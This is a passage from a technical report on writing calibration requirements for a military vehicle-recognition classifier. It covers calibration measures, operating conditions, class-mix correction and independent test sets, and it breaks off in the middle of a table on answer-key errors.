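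The guarantee applies to someone who acts whenever the probability reaches a threshold τ, with a loss of τ for each false report and 1 − τ for each miss. This person's average loss exceeds the lowest achievable with a monotone rule by at most twice the Cutoff Calibration Error. A monotone rule never acts on a lower probability while declining to act on a higher one. Rossellini and colleagues defend this restriction as common sense, since nobody would carry an umbrella only when the chance of rain was between 20 and 50 percent.

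The condition matters in the example with 0.74 and 0.76. Acting at 0.75 gives a loss of 0.375. The best monotone rule, acting on everything or on nothing, gives 0.1875. A rule that acted on 0.74 but not on 0.76 would have zero loss, but the guarantee excludes it from the comparison.

They also ran 100 simulations. In each, they drew 500 cases from a curve relating one input to the chance of an event, fitted a logistic regression model, and acted on its probabilities at a threshold of 0.35. The curves varied in how badly the model fitted them. Low ECE and low Cutoff Calibration Error were both associated with low avoidable loss, while distance from calibration had a noisy and sometimes negligible relationship with it. The simulation supports the claim about decisions, but because the researchers computed all three measures from the true curves, it doesn't support the claim about testing.

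They prove a bound on the estimation error that holds for any classifier and any data. The bound is loose. For 10,000 images and 95 percent certainty, it allows the estimate to be off by 0.22, more than four times a limit of 0.05. Actual errors are usually much smaller. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports later experiments in which estimates of Cutoff Calibration Error from 1,000 samples had standard deviations of only 0.012 to 0.016.

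The larger problem for a program office is that the guarantee is an average over all images, so by the e-over-p rule it weakens as declarations get rarer. The overconfident classifier has a Cutoff Calibration Error of 0.008 for launchers, so the guarantee allows an avoidable loss of 0.016 per image. Over 10,000 images, that totals 160, or 0.8 per declaration if all of the loss falls on the 200 declarations. The largest possible loss from a single mistake at this threshold is 0.9, so the guarantee excludes almost nothing.

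The conditional limit avoids this by dividing by the number of declarations. It is testable because the group is fixed in advance and the tester needs to estimate only one average. It also gives some guidance on whether to act on the declarations. If a false declaration is nine times as harmful as a missed launcher and the gap is g, forwarding all the declarations does at most 10 × g more harm per declaration than withholding them all, measured in missed launchers. For a limit of 0.05, that is half a missed launcher per declaration. This bound does not show whether the system should have withheld some of the declarations, which is another reason to check the band just above the threshold.

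### Newer measures

Bairaktari and colleagues object to the monotone condition because a classifier can be wrong in ways that no monotone correction would repair, and they think a measure should cover those errors too. They repeated the simulation with a model that reported the reverse of each probability. Cutoff Calibration Error still set an upper limit on the avoidable loss but no longer rose and fell with it.

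Their replacement, Soft-Binned Calibration Decision Loss (SCDL), rounds each probability to a grid and measures how much a decision-maker could lose by trusting the rounded values. The grid gets coarser as the measured loss gets larger. SCDL gives an upper limit on the avoidable loss for any decision with bounded stakes, monotone or not, and the tester can estimate it almost as precisely as Cutoff Calibration Error. In the reversed simulation, SCDL tracked the loss moderately well, but binned ECE tracked it better.

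SCDL's guarantee holds only if users round probabilities in the same random way before they act. With an SCDL of 0.10, the grid has steps of one sixteenth, so a launcher probability of 0.90 becomes 0.9375 four times in ten and 0.875 otherwise. The vehicle system would forward the same image on some runs and not on others, which would be hard to explain to a commander. Bairaktari and colleagues say that always rounding down preserves the guarantees but can make the measure jump when probabilities change slightly.

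For a forwarding rule, the monotone condition seems reasonable most of the time, though decoys might be an exception. If an enemy builds dummies that look more like textbook launchers than real launchers do, labels at 0.99 could be wrong more often than labels at 0.92. Bairaktari and colleagues also summarise a broader finding from *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) that a measure takes more data to estimate when it covers a wider range of corrections. A measure that covers every possible correction can't be estimated at all if users take each probability at face value.

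Chatterjee and Barber address the choice of bins instead. Their measure, rankECE, sorts the outputs by probability, multiplies each output's error by its neighbour's, and averages the products. The products tend to be positive when both neighbours are overconfident on average, and they average out to zero when the classifier is calibrated. The expected result never exceeds the true squared ECE and is close to it when the calibration gap changes smoothly with confidence. A tester could apply rankECE to the declarations alone to look for cancelling errors. In the example with 150 and 50 declarations, it would average about 0.006, compared with 0.0009 for the square of the signed gap, although with only 200 labels chance could easily produce a difference of that size. rankECE can't show whether the errors are over- or underconfident.

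SCDL and rankECE are averages too. Computed over all 10,000 images, either one would dilute the launcher declarations just as ECE does.

### Thresholds that move

A limit tied to a threshold of 0.90 may soon become irrelevant. A unit short of analysts might lower the threshold to 0.80, and one embarrassed by false reports might raise it to 0.95. *Automatic Target Recognition User Interface Tool*, an Air Force thesis by Kerns, describes a spreadsheet for choosing among recognition algorithms. The spreadsheet let users enter their own parameters and allowed for changes in the operational environment, which suggests that the military has long expected preferences to vary.

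Calibration should make such changes safe. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) notes that users of a calibrated classifier know how to move the threshold when the costs or the mix of classes change. But it also notes that a developer can choose to calibrate a classifier at only one threshold, because above and below that point a yes-or-no decision depends only on the order of the scores. A vendor facing a limit at 0.90 has a strong incentive to calibrate only there.

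The office should therefore test a range of thresholds, which it can derive from the cost ratios users might plausibly hold. Ratios of 4, 9 and 19 to one give thresholds of 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a study of how to allocate donated kidneys, similarly fixes seven cost ratios in advance, corresponding to thresholds from 0.10 to 0.91, and reports the cost of each policy at each ratio.

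Separate bands (0.80 to 0.90, 0.90 to 0.95, and 0.95 to 1) work better than overlapping groups such as "0.80 and above", because errors in different bands can't cancel each other out. In the example with 150 and 50 declarations, the middle band has a gap of 0.15 and fails. However, each band contains fewer launcher labels, so chance affects its results more.

Users who act at 0.60 would still be outside the tested range. The office can ask the vendor to lock the setting to that range, or at least to display a warning when the setting is outside it. Neither measure controls how a commander interprets a score, so a commander could still privately take 0.95 to mean "probably".

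### A minimum share of launchers declared

A vendor can meet every limit described so far by declaring almost nothing. Temperature scaling with a large enough constant pushes nearly all confidences below 0.90. Brom and Weigang saw a related effect in rules that choose a threshold to meet an accuracy target. One cautious rule almost never missed a 99 percent target, but for two versions of Laya it decided about one item in 1,000 and sent the rest to people. Their test counted a rule that decided nothing as having met its target, so they report the number of decisions beside every failure rate.

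Military researchers have used a similar safeguard for two decades. Laine (2005), in *Optimization of Automatic Target Recognition with a Reject Option*, a dissertation at the Air Force Institute of Technology, chose thresholds that kept error rates acceptable and capped the share of targets the system could decline to label. Performance was sensitive to both limits. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) also limits two kinds of error, but it looks for the rule that leaves the fewest cases undecided instead of capping their share.

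For the vehicle classifier, the minimum should be a share of the true launchers. A minimum share of all images would depend on how many launchers the test happened to include, and a vendor could reach it by declaring trucks. Suppose the 10,000 images contain 120 launchers, and the office requires the system to declare at least 80 percent of them, with overconfidence of no more than 0.05. Here are three possible products, each with a mean confidence of 0.95 on its declarations:

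| Product | Declarations | Correct | Overconfidence | Launchers declared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 200 | 110 | 0.40 | 92% | Fails on overconfidence |
| Timid | 5 | 5 | −0.05 | 4% | Fails on the minimum |
| Balanced | 108 | 100 | 0.02 | 83% | Passes |

A product with no declarations has no calibration gap to measure, so the criterion should treat it as a failure.

The minimum also rules out honest vendors whose products aren't good enough. If the vendor of the overconfident product corrected its confidence scores, the scores on the 200 launcher labels would drop to about 0.55, and all 200 would go to an analyst. The classifier would be calibrated and much safer, but the unit would receive no automatic launcher reports.

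Some combinations of limits are impossible to meet. Brom and Weigang prove that no rule for accepting outputs can be more accurate than the information in the input allows. If haze or camouflage hides half the launchers so well that even a perfect reading of the image would give them a probability of 0.70, a calibrated classifier can declare at most the other half at 0.90. A requirement to declare 80 percent would then reward overconfidence or drive away careful bidders. Before fixing the minimum, the office should try at least one existing classifier on sample imagery. If it declares too few launchers for the mission, the office can give the classifier more information, such as a second pass of the drone, or an easier task, such as separating launchers and heavy trucks from everything else.

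## Stating the operating conditions in which the limit must hold

A classifier that keeps its overconfidence below 0.05 over open desert may exceed that limit over woodland, even with the same software. Suppose it labels some vehicles as launchers with 0.95 confidence. These labels are right 98 percent of the time when the vehicle stands in the open, but 60 percent of the time when trees or a net hide part of it. In the desert test, 92 percent of the labels are for vehicles in the open, so about 95 percent are right and the classifier looks calibrated. Over woodland, half are for partly hidden vehicles, so only 79 percent are right and the classifier is overconfident by 0.16.

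A change of scene doesn't always break calibration. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026) prove in *Expectation Consistency Loss* that calibration carries over to a new setting exactly when the images at each confidence level are, on average, as likely to be labelled correctly as before. If the classifier had reported 0.98 for vehicles in the open and 0.60 for partly hidden ones, it would have stayed calibrated in any mix of the two. The proof assumes that a given picture is equally likely to show a launcher in both settings, which stops being true if the enemy starts using decoys.

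### Calibration before and after a change of conditions

In the most relevant experiment, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (*Beyond Accuracy*, 2026) tested 16 image models on four collections of satellite and aerial pictures. They trained a simple classifier on top of each model, then added synthetic cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test pictures at five levels of severity. These are the averages at the middle level.

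| Test pictures | ECE, models pretrained on overhead imagery | ECE, models pretrained on everyday photographs | Accuracy, all 16 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.034 | 0.038 | 84% |
| Cloud | 0.40 | 0.24 | 34% |
| Sensor noise | 0.69 | 0.43 | 15% |
| Motion blur | 0.17 | 0.07 | 66% |

On clean pictures, both groups of models would meet a limit of 0.05 on average calibration error. Both would fail it under every type of corruption, and nearly all the error was overconfidence. The models pretrained on overhead imagery did no better than the others on clean pictures and became more overconfident on corrupted ones, although a vendor may advertise such pretraining as an advantage.

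Results on clean pictures were also a poor guide to choosing among the models. The rank correlation between calibration on clean pictures and calibration under mid-level cloud was 0.07, where 1 means the two rankings agree and a value near 0 means they are unrelated. Sixteen models are too few to estimate that figure precisely, but the agreement weakened as severity increased for all three corruptions.

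Some of these numbers overstate what a program office should expect. The noisy pictures were close to useless, with accuracy at 15 percent, so no sensible specification would cover them. Lehmann and colleagues also froze the large models and trained only the final layer, so a fully retrained product might behave differently. Motion blur is probably the closest to ordinary bad imagery, and it still raised the ECE of the overhead-imagery models fivefold.

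Real weather gives a more varied picture. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five object detectors on clear daytime driving scenes and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The ECE of one detector, DETR, rose from 0.438 in clear weather to 0.579 at night. Another, Faster R-CNN, went from 0.202 to 0.244 in fog, although its detection score did not fall at all, so a test of accuracy alone would have missed the change. (The bad-weather scenes came from a separate dataset, so differences in cameras and roads may account for part of these results.)

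Three detectors from the YOLO family had an ECE of about 0.02 or less in all conditions, yet their detection scores fell by more than half at night. One YOLO model's score for trucks fell by 91 percent, though the night scenes contained only 22 trucks. The ECE may have stayed low because detectors output many boxes with near-zero confidence.

*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) draws a similar lesson from two earlier studies of detectors. When conditions changed, performance suffered mainly because the detectors missed objects. In fog, recalibration could correct the confidence scores, but the detector still located objects less well. Both studies set their thresholds on data from the training conditions, so neither could guarantee a miss rate in other conditions. The minimum share of launchers declared therefore needs to be specified for the same conditions as the calibration limit.

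There is less evidence on how location affects calibration. Lehmann and colleagues cite EarthShift, a 2026 benchmark in which models lost roughly 15 to 20 percent of their performance on new regions, sensors and periods, but the benchmark did not measure calibration.

Temperature scaling doesn't solve the problem if the vendor fits it on clean images. In the cloud test above, it moved the ECE of the overhead-imagery models from 0.400 to 0.403. Dong and colleagues saw a similar result with a small network that learned to read digits from two collections of handwriting and then had to read house numbers in street photographs. Temperature scaling reduced its ECE only from 0.619 to 0.613. Their own method, which uses unlabelled street photographs, reduced it to 0.215, and calibrating with labelled ones reduced it to 0.010. A program office that wants a limit to hold in haze should make sure the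 vendor gets labelled images taken in haze, separate from those in the acceptance test.

### Standard and extended conditions in radar target recognition

US Air Force researchers faced a version of this problem in the 1990s with MSTAR, a joint program with the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency that developed software to recognise ground vehicles in radar images. Ross and Mossing (1999), who describe its evaluation method, credit the program with helping to develop the concept of extensibility, which is roughly how well a recogniser performs under conditions its training data did not cover.

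The released MSTAR images show ten vehicle classes. According to *Discriminative models for robust image classification* (2016), the images vary in the radar's angle above the target, the direction the vehicle faces, the individual vehicle (by serial number) and the position of movable parts. Researchers test on these images under standard operating conditions, which closely resemble the training data, and extended operating conditions, which differ from it in a stated way.

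In SAR target recognition, "standard operating conditions" are narrow. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) follows the usual set-up, in which the training images come from a depression angle of 17° and the test images from 15°. A vendor could therefore truthfully report excellent results "under standard operating conditions" after changing the viewing angle by only two degrees. The paper's extended conditions include different versions of two vehicles, the BMP2 and the T72, and images with artificial noise.

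*Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020), a survey, reports that researchers have used so many versions of the standard and extended sets that direct comparison across the field is impossible. A contract should therefore state the angles, vehicle versions and noise levels rather than rely on the labels "standard" and "extended". It also can't take a calibration limit from this literature, which commonly presents results as a table of true classes against assigned ones, without confidence.

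### Writing the conditions down

Aviation engineers have a more complete format. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) lists a product's operating conditions as parameters, each with a range of permitted values and, where relevant, how often the values occur. The parameters cover the environment, the operation of the aircraft and the health of the system. A first draft for the vehicle classifier, with made-up values, might look like this.

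| Factor | Range in which the limit applies | Division |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Two named cameras | Colour; thermal |
| Distance to vehicle | 0.5 to 3 km | Up to 1.5 km; beyond |
| Viewing angle below the horizontal | 20° to 90° | Up to 45°; steeper |
| Light | Day or night for thermal; day only for colour | Day; night |
| Weather | Visibility of at least 5 km | Clear; haze or rain |
| Concealment | Up to half the vehicle hidden | Open; net or trees |
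| Launcher variant | Models listed in an annex | In the developer's data; absent from it |
| Image compression | Video link at 2 to 10 megabits per second | Below 5; 5 and above |

A condition cell is a combination of one value from each factor, such as a thermal camera at night, at long distance, in haze and so on. Eight factors with two values each give 256 cells. Excluding those that pair the colour camera with night leaves 192.

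The office should write the conditions first for the whole system and then for the classifier, as *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) does for software that spots other aircraft and drones. A zoom lens can make a launcher at 3 km look larger than one at 1 km, so the classifier's conditions might replace distance with the vehicle's length in pixels. Commanders need the distance in kilometres to know when to rely on the system, while testers need the length in pixels.

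Drafters can check for missing factors against *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of radar work that lists changes in a target's pose and shape, partial blocking by other objects, and interference such as electronic jamming. If the limit is also to hold when system health declines, as with a dirty lens or an ageing sensor, the contract has to state this, because sensor noise had the worst effect in the overhead-imagery experiment.

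Testers should assign every image to its cell before anyone scores it, using recorded measurements wherever possible. Otherwise, after a failed test, the vendor could argue that the failed images were too hazy to count.

### Three ways to combine the cells

This example uses only weather and concealment to keep the arithmetic small, and assumes that a product makes 200 launcher declarations with a mean confidence of 0.95 in every cell.

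| Cell | Declarations | Correct | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, open | 120 | 114 | 0.00 |
| Haze, open | 40 | 37 | 0.025 |
| Clear, concealed | 25 | 22 | 0.07 |
| Haze, concealed | 15 | 9 | 0.35 |
| All | 200 | 182 | 0.04 |

The product passes if the limit of 0.05 applies to the average, but it fails in both concealed cells if the limit applies to every cell. When the launcher is under a net in haze, 6 of 15 reports are false.

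An average over cells can hide a bad cell, just as an average over labels can hide a bad class. The average also depends on the mix of conditions, which the enemy partly controls. If the enemy moves launchers under nets and the declarations end up evenly spread over the four cells, the same product has an average overconfidence of 0.11.

Setting a limit in every cell avoids this, but it treats all cells as equally important, and small cells can easily fail by chance. A perfectly calibrated product with 25 declarations at 0.95 in a cell would exceed a gap of 0.05 by chance about one time in eight. With ten such cells, it would fail in at least one about three times in four, unless the pass rule allows for chance.

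The remaining option is to set a strict limit, say 0.05, in a few named critical cells and a looser one, say 0.10, elsewhere. The product in the table fails this test too, because its gap of 0.35 exceeds both limits. Suppose the vendor reduces that gap to 0.08. The product would then pass if the office had named the two open cells as critical, but fail if it had named the concealed ones. An enemy is likely to hide its launchers, so the concealed cells are the better choice, even though they supply the fewest declarations.

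This third rule is probably the best for most programs, provided the office names the cells before the test and the system is used more cautiously where the looser limit applies. With a limit of 0.10, labels with a confidence of 0.90 may be right only 80 percent of the time. Raising the action threshold to 0.95 in those cells would bring that minimum back to 85 percent, the same as under the strict limit at 0.90. This works only for conditions the system can recognise in flight, such as distance or light.

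The strict limit can be realistic even in bad weather. *Lean Learning Beyond Clouds* compared several land-mapping methods, and one that accounts for disagreements between optical and radar images stayed close to calibrated under cloud at all confidence levels.

### Behaviour outside the stated conditions

No list of operating conditions will be complete. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the Department of the Air Force (DAF), says deployed models are certain to encounter conditions absent from their training data. A vendor can't reasonably promise calibration in a dust storm that nobody has photographed, but it can promise what the software will do there, and the office can test that promise.

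| Required behaviour | Test on images outside the conditions | Test on images inside them |
|---|---|---|
| Lower confidence | False launcher declarations per 1,000 images stay below a limit | The calibration limit and the minimum share of launchers declared still hold |
| Flag: attach a warning and send the label to an analyst | At least a set share of images get the warning | No more than a set share get it |
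| Abstention: give no label | The software gives no label for at least a set share of images | The minimum share of launchers declared still holds |

Each behaviour needs the right-hand test because software that flags everything, or never answers, would pass the other one.

Lower confidence is the least dependable of these behaviours. Lehmann and colleagues tested whether dropping the least confident 10 percent of answers would raise accuracy on the rest. It did on clean pictures, but the gain disappeared as corruption increased, because the models were confident in their mistakes. Replacing the final layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical method with a built-in measure of uncertainty, roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud. It also tripled the ECE on clean pictures, from 0.036 to 0.108. A vendor using this method could therefore pass the test for unfamiliar conditions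 but fail the main calibration test.

A flag can often rely on data other than the classifier's confidence. The drone already records its altitude, camera angle, time of day and link speed, so ordinary software can compare them with the stated ranges. This comparison won't reveal a new type of launcher or an unusual net. For those, Lehmann and colleagues suggest detectors for unfamiliar patterns inside the network, but it is still unclear whether such signals lead to better-calibrated predictions.

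The test images should include some kinds that the contract doesn't name. If the contract lists snow, dust and a failed sensor as the conditions outside the stated operating conditions, the vendor can train the software to recognise just those three.

### Multicalibration and overlapping groups

A test can also use overlapping groups instead of separate cells, by checking for multicalibration, which means calibration within every group on a list. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) gives the example of a hospital's risk score. Among all patients with a score of 0.3, about 30 percent may have the bad outcome, while the score is too high for older patients and too low for those at a particular clinic, and some patients belong to both groups.

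For the vehicle classifier, the groups could include all declarations in haze, all concealed launchers and all thermal images. Eight factors give 16 groups instead of 192 cells, and each group contains far more declarations than a cell. In the four-cell table, the haze group has 55 declarations and an overconfidence of 0.11. The concealed group has 40 declarations and an overconfidence of 0.175. Both groups fail, so evaluators can detect the fault without having to judge a cell of 15 declarations.

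Checking haze and concealment as separate groups can miss a failure that occurs when they are combined. If the product were underconfident for concealed launchers in clear air and for open ones in haze, those errors could offset severe overconfidence for concealed launchers in haze, and both groups could look fine. The office should therefore add the few combinations it fears most as groups of their own. It should also apply the limit to each group's own gap between confidence and accuracy, because the usual weighting by group size would reduce a gap of 0.175 to 0.035, and the product would pass.

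A vendor can't simply correct one group after another. Lowering the confidence of every concealed declaration by 0.175 would make those in clear air underconfident by about 0.10 and leave those in haze overconfident by about 0.18. Correcting the haze group next would make the concealed group miscalibrated again, because 15 declarations belong to both. Multicalibration algorithms look for one set of probabilities that is well calibrated for every group.

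Requiring calibration within each group, or multicalibration, takes more data when there are many groups. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* shows that the number of labelled examples needed to reach an error of ε grows as 1/ε³ when the list of groups grows as ε shrinks, compared with 1/ε² for ordinary calibration. At ε = 0.05, ignoring constant factors, that is 8,000 examples instead of 400. For a short, fixed list, the rate stays at 1/ε². Having many groups can also make checking difficult. Okoroafor proves that for some very large families of groups, computing the multicalibration error of someone else's model is harder than training a multicalibrated one. If a contract lists 20 groups, the tester only has to count predictions and outcomes in each group.

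### When there are too many cells to test

An obvious objection is that meeting these requirements would take too much testing. The test on 10,000 images produced only 200 declarations, about one for each of the 192 cells, and a ninth factor with two values would double the number of cells. The Department of Defense acknowledges in its guidebook that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because they have so many parameters.

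Combinatorial designs reduce the number of combinations a tester must try. With eight factors of two values each, six well-chosen combinations are enough to include every pair of values at least once, and twelve are enough for every set of three. Avoiding impossible pairs, such as the colour camera at night, may take a few more. The six can be chosen so that each value appears in three of them. If the 200 declarations were split equally among the six, about 100 would cover haze, about 100 concealment, and so on, which suits the overlapping groups. But both designs could miss a fault that appears only when four factors coincide. And if one combination fails, the tester will need more images to find out which factor caused the failure.

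Ranking cells by risk lets the office concentrate test images where mistakes would do the most harm. The office can score each cell by how often the unit will meet it, how much harm a false report would do there, and how likely the classifier is to be overconfident. Published experiments help a little in judging overconfidence. Cloud and noise did more damage than blur, and night reduced the driving detectors' accuracy more than fog did. But these results are averages over other models, and the model that was best calibrated under cloud in Lehmann and colleagues' test was unremarkable under blur. The test should also include some lower-ranked cells, chosen at random and without the vendor knowing which.

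Simulation can find the weak cells cheaply. The National Academies recommend investing in synthetic data and digital twins (detailed virtual copies of equipment and its surroundings) for situations where real data are scarce or hard to collect. A tester can also add increasing amounts of cloud, noise and blur to existing images, as Lehmann and colleagues did. If overconfidence jumps at a certain level of haze, the program should send a drone to collect real images at that level. Passing the simulation should not count as passing the cell, because artificial haze only approximates real haze. Compression is an exception, since running real images through the drone's own compression software reproduces the condition exactly.

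## Class mix, independence and labels in the acceptance test set

After choosing the operating conditions, the program office has to decide how many launchers to put in the test. Because launchers are rare, a test team may want to use equal numbers of launchers and other vehicles, but doing so changes what a confidence of 0.90 means.

Suppose the classifier is calibrated on a balanced set of 10,000 images, and a unit then uses it where one vehicle in 100 is a launcher.

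| | Balanced test | In the field |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers | 5,000 | 100 |
| Other vehicles | 5,000 | 9,900 |
| Launchers given a launcher probability of 0.90 | 3,600 (72%) | 72 (72%) |
| Other vehicles given 0.90 | 400 (8%) | 792 (8%) |
| Share of the 0.90 outputs that show launchers | 90% | 8.3% |

The classifier handles each kind of vehicle exactly as well as before, but other vehicles are now so common that the 8 percent it wrongly reports as launchers far outnumber the 72 percent of launchers it correctly reports. The system forwards 792 false reports along with 72 true ones, so the probability that a vehicle with an output of 0.90 is a launcher is only about 0.083.

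### Correcting for the base rate

Bayes' rule gives the correction, which is simplest to calculate using odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by one minus its probability, so a probability of 0.90 is odds of 9.

> odds in the field = odds in the test × (base-rate odds in the field ÷ base-rate odds in the test)

The base-rate odds are 1 in the balanced test and 1/99 in the field. The corrected odds are 9 × 1/99 = 1/11, which is a probability of 1/12, or 0.083. For its field probability to be 0.90, an image would need odds of 891 on the balanced set, or a probability of 0.9989.

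With ten classes, the software multiplies each class's probability by that class's share in the field, divides by its share in the test, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the test had equal numbers of all ten classes, while the field has 1 percent launchers, 60 percent trucks and equal shares of the other eight. For the image that got 0.93 for launcher, 0.04 for truck and 0.03 for the other eight combined, the launcher probability drops to 0.27 and the truck probability rises to 0.69. This changes the label to "truck", which temperature scaling cannot do.

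The correction assumes that launchers and every other class look the same in the field as in the test, so that the table's 72 percent and 8 percent still apply. This assumption fails if the enemy starts hiding launchers under nets, or if the other vehicles in the new area include more heavy trucks that resemble launchers.

The vendor's training data can cause the same problem. The Department of Defense's guidebook mentions "giraffing", in which a model reports giraffes in pictures that contain none because its training set had too many giraffes. If a vendor trains a model on data in which launchers are overrepresented and doesn't correct for it, the model's launcher probabilities will probably be too high.

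### Two ways to write the requirement

The simpler way is to fix the class mix of the test:

> The limit applies to a test set in which launchers make up 1 percent of the vehicles.

This suits a camera watching one road, where the mix is fairly stable. A drone unit that moves between areas needs outputs that it can adjust:

> The user can enter a launcher base rate from 0.1 to 5 percent, and the classifier shall report probabilities for that base rate. The limit applies at 0.5 percent and at 1 percent.

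The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set a government precedent in speaker recognition, in which software judges whether a recording contains a particular person's voice. NIST required every system in its 2024 evaluation to output a log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how much more probable the evidence is if the person is present than if not. The ratio doesn't include a base rate, so the user supplies one. The tutorial *Out of a hundred trials, how many errors does your speaker verifier make?* (2021) recommends calibrated outputs of this kind because they give users more flexibility, and criticises thresholds that users set by fixing a false-accept rate.

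For the vehicle classifier, an output of 0.90 on the balanced set corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 72 ÷ 8 = 9, with a logarithm of 2.2. NIST's 2016 evaluation plan sets the action threshold at the logarithm of:

> (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss) × (1 − base rate) ÷ base rate

If a false launcher report is nine times as bad as a missed launcher, the threshold is 6.8 at a base rate of 1 percent and 7.5 at 0.5 percent. NIST scored the same outputs at both base rates and averaged the results, so a developer couldn't tune a system to only one of them. *The 2024 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Greenberg, Diduch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the latest round updated the cost parameters, so a drafter should borrow the method but not the 2016 values.

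The 2016 plan also includes a measure of the ratios themselves, called Cllr, which NIST describes as penalising errors in calibration. It averages the penalties for targets and non-targets separately, so the class mix of the test doesn't affect it. Lower scores are better, and a system that always reports a ratio of 1, which carries no information, scores 1. If the vehicle classifier gives correct ratios for the two groups in the table (those at 0.90 and all the rest), it scores 0.66. If the vendor inflates every ratio tenfold, the score rises to 1.25, which is worse than giving no information. Because Cllr is another average over all images, it can supplement a limit on the launcher declarations but can't replace it.

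If outputs are adjustable, the unit has to enter a sensible base rate. If it enters 1 percent when the true rate is 0.1 percent, an output of 0.90 will be right only 47 percent of the time. The office should specify who sets the base rate and what intelligence they base it on.

### Representative data and rare events

At a base rate of 1 percent, a representative test needs 10,000 images to include 100 launchers. Machine-learning developers normally want data that are statistically similar to what the system will encounter, but many military systems have to work on very rare events. For these systems, the Department of Defense warns in the guidebook that representative data will not be enough and "may be counterproductive".

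Reweighting lets a test team collect extra launchers and still estimate results for the field. The team weights each image by its class's share in the field divided by that class's share in the test. Suppose the test has 2,000 launchers and 8,000 other vehicles, the classifier is set to a base rate of 1 percent, and every declaration has a confidence of 0.95.

| | Declared in the test | Weight | Weighted count |
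|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers | 1,600 | 0.01 ÷ 0.20 = 0.05 | 80 |
| Other vehicles | 16 | 0.99 ÷ 0.80 = 1.2375 | 19.8 |
| Share correct | 99% | | 80% |

Without weights, the classifier looks underconfident by 0.04. With them, it is overconfident by 0.15 and fails a limit of 0.05.

Each false declaration now counts about 25 times as much as a correct one, so the result depends heavily on 16 images. With 10 false declarations instead of 16, the weighted share correct would be 87 percent. Adding images of launchers would hardly reduce this dependence, although it would give a better estimate of how many launchers the classifier finds. The team also needs many images of other vehicles, especially those that resemble launchers. If it deliberately adds heavy trucks, it should weight them by their own share in the field, or they will make the classifier look worse than it is.

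Reweighting relies on the same assumption as the Bayes correction, and it can't make up for a type of vehicle that is missing from the test. The office should write down the field shares before the test, because a vendor that could choose them afterwards would choose a high launcher share.

### Four kinds of data set

The Department of Defense manual on operational testing separates four kinds of data.

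| Data set | Purpose | Relation to the other data | Do developers see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Fitting the model; never for evaluating operational performance | Real, synthetic or both | Yes |
| Validation | Checking how well the model is learning and tuning its settings | Same population as the training data | Yes |
| Test | Assessing the finished model's capabilities and limitations | May come from the same population | Yes, developers and testers share it |
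| Independent test | Evaluating operational performance | No instance in common with the other three | No |

The independent set must be representative of operations, draw on existing material such as defence planning scenarios, and allow for spurious or erroneous inputs. It should include examples unlike the training data and become more comprehensive over time. The program manager sets up a "trusted agent" to help develop and maintain the test data. The test organisations, working with that agent, must withhold the data they reserve for independent testing.

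A contract should use the full phrase "independent test set", because a vendor could argue in good faith that it was entitled to see a "test set". Under the manual's definition, developers and testers share a "test dataset", while the manual's withholding rule refers to "the test datasets for independent" testing.

The 2025 guidebook describes a looser practice, in which developers set aside 10 to 30 percent of their data for testing and outside testers may get part of that as their independent set. Test data from the same collection as the training data will share its cameras, places and vehicles. But the guidebook also cautions that a test set too unlike the training data could make the model fail without teaching testers much. Testers can limit this problem by reporting results for familiar and unfamiliar conditions separately.

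Civil testing is moving towards withheld data as well. In July, NIST (2026) launched a program that tests volunteers' models on data the volunteers can't see. It began with three tests and results from one model, and NIST aims eventually to extend it to controlled but unclassified information. A defence program can't rely on it yet, but it could copy the arrangement of having a neutral party hold the data and run the models.

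### Why calibration needs withheld data more than accuracy does

A vendor that knows the test set may need to adjust only one number to improve its model's calibration on that set, whereas raising accuracy requires changing the labels the model assigns to individual images.

Suppose the classifier reports 0.99 on its launcher declarations, and 92 percent of them are correct in a test set that the vendor has seen. The vendor applies temperature scaling with a constant of 1.88. If nearly all the remaining probability belongs to one other class, this turns 0.99 into 0.92, and the gap between confidence and accuracy falls from 0.07 to zero. In another region, where only 80 percent of such declarations are correct, the gap is still 0.12. The classifier makes the same mistakes after scaling, and the perfect test result doesn't show that its confidence is too high in the other region.

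The vendor can pass a retest on the same images without ever seeing them. If the test team reports that the declarations are overconfident by 0.07, the vendor knows roughly how far to lower the stated confidence. Learning that accuracy is 84 percent would give it no such shortcut. The team should therefore use the shared test set to help the vendor diagnose faults, and use new images for any retest.

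*Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2024) shows how much a single fitted number can depend on the test set. Its method for testing software that estimates customers' ages at shop tills sets the age threshold after the test, just high enough to catch every customer under 18. In a simulation with 60 minors, that threshold was 23.4 years. With a fresh set of 600 minors it was 26.9, and with 1,500 it was 25.1, so a threshold of 23.4 would have let at least one minor through in each larger set. The researchers accept that choosing the threshold afterwards can make a system look more reliable than it is, and suggest that developers could specify it in advance.

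Rescaling is a legitimate correction if the vendor fits the scaling constant to its own validation data. The vendor should deliver that constant as part of the software before the team runs the independent test.

### Errors in the answer key

Calibration results also depend on the answer key, the list of what each test image really shows. An error rate of 3 percent in the key means 6 wrong entries among 200 declarations, enough to turn a pass into a fail or a fail into a pass under a limit of 0.05.

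| | Mean confidence | Really correct | True gap | Correct according to the key | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
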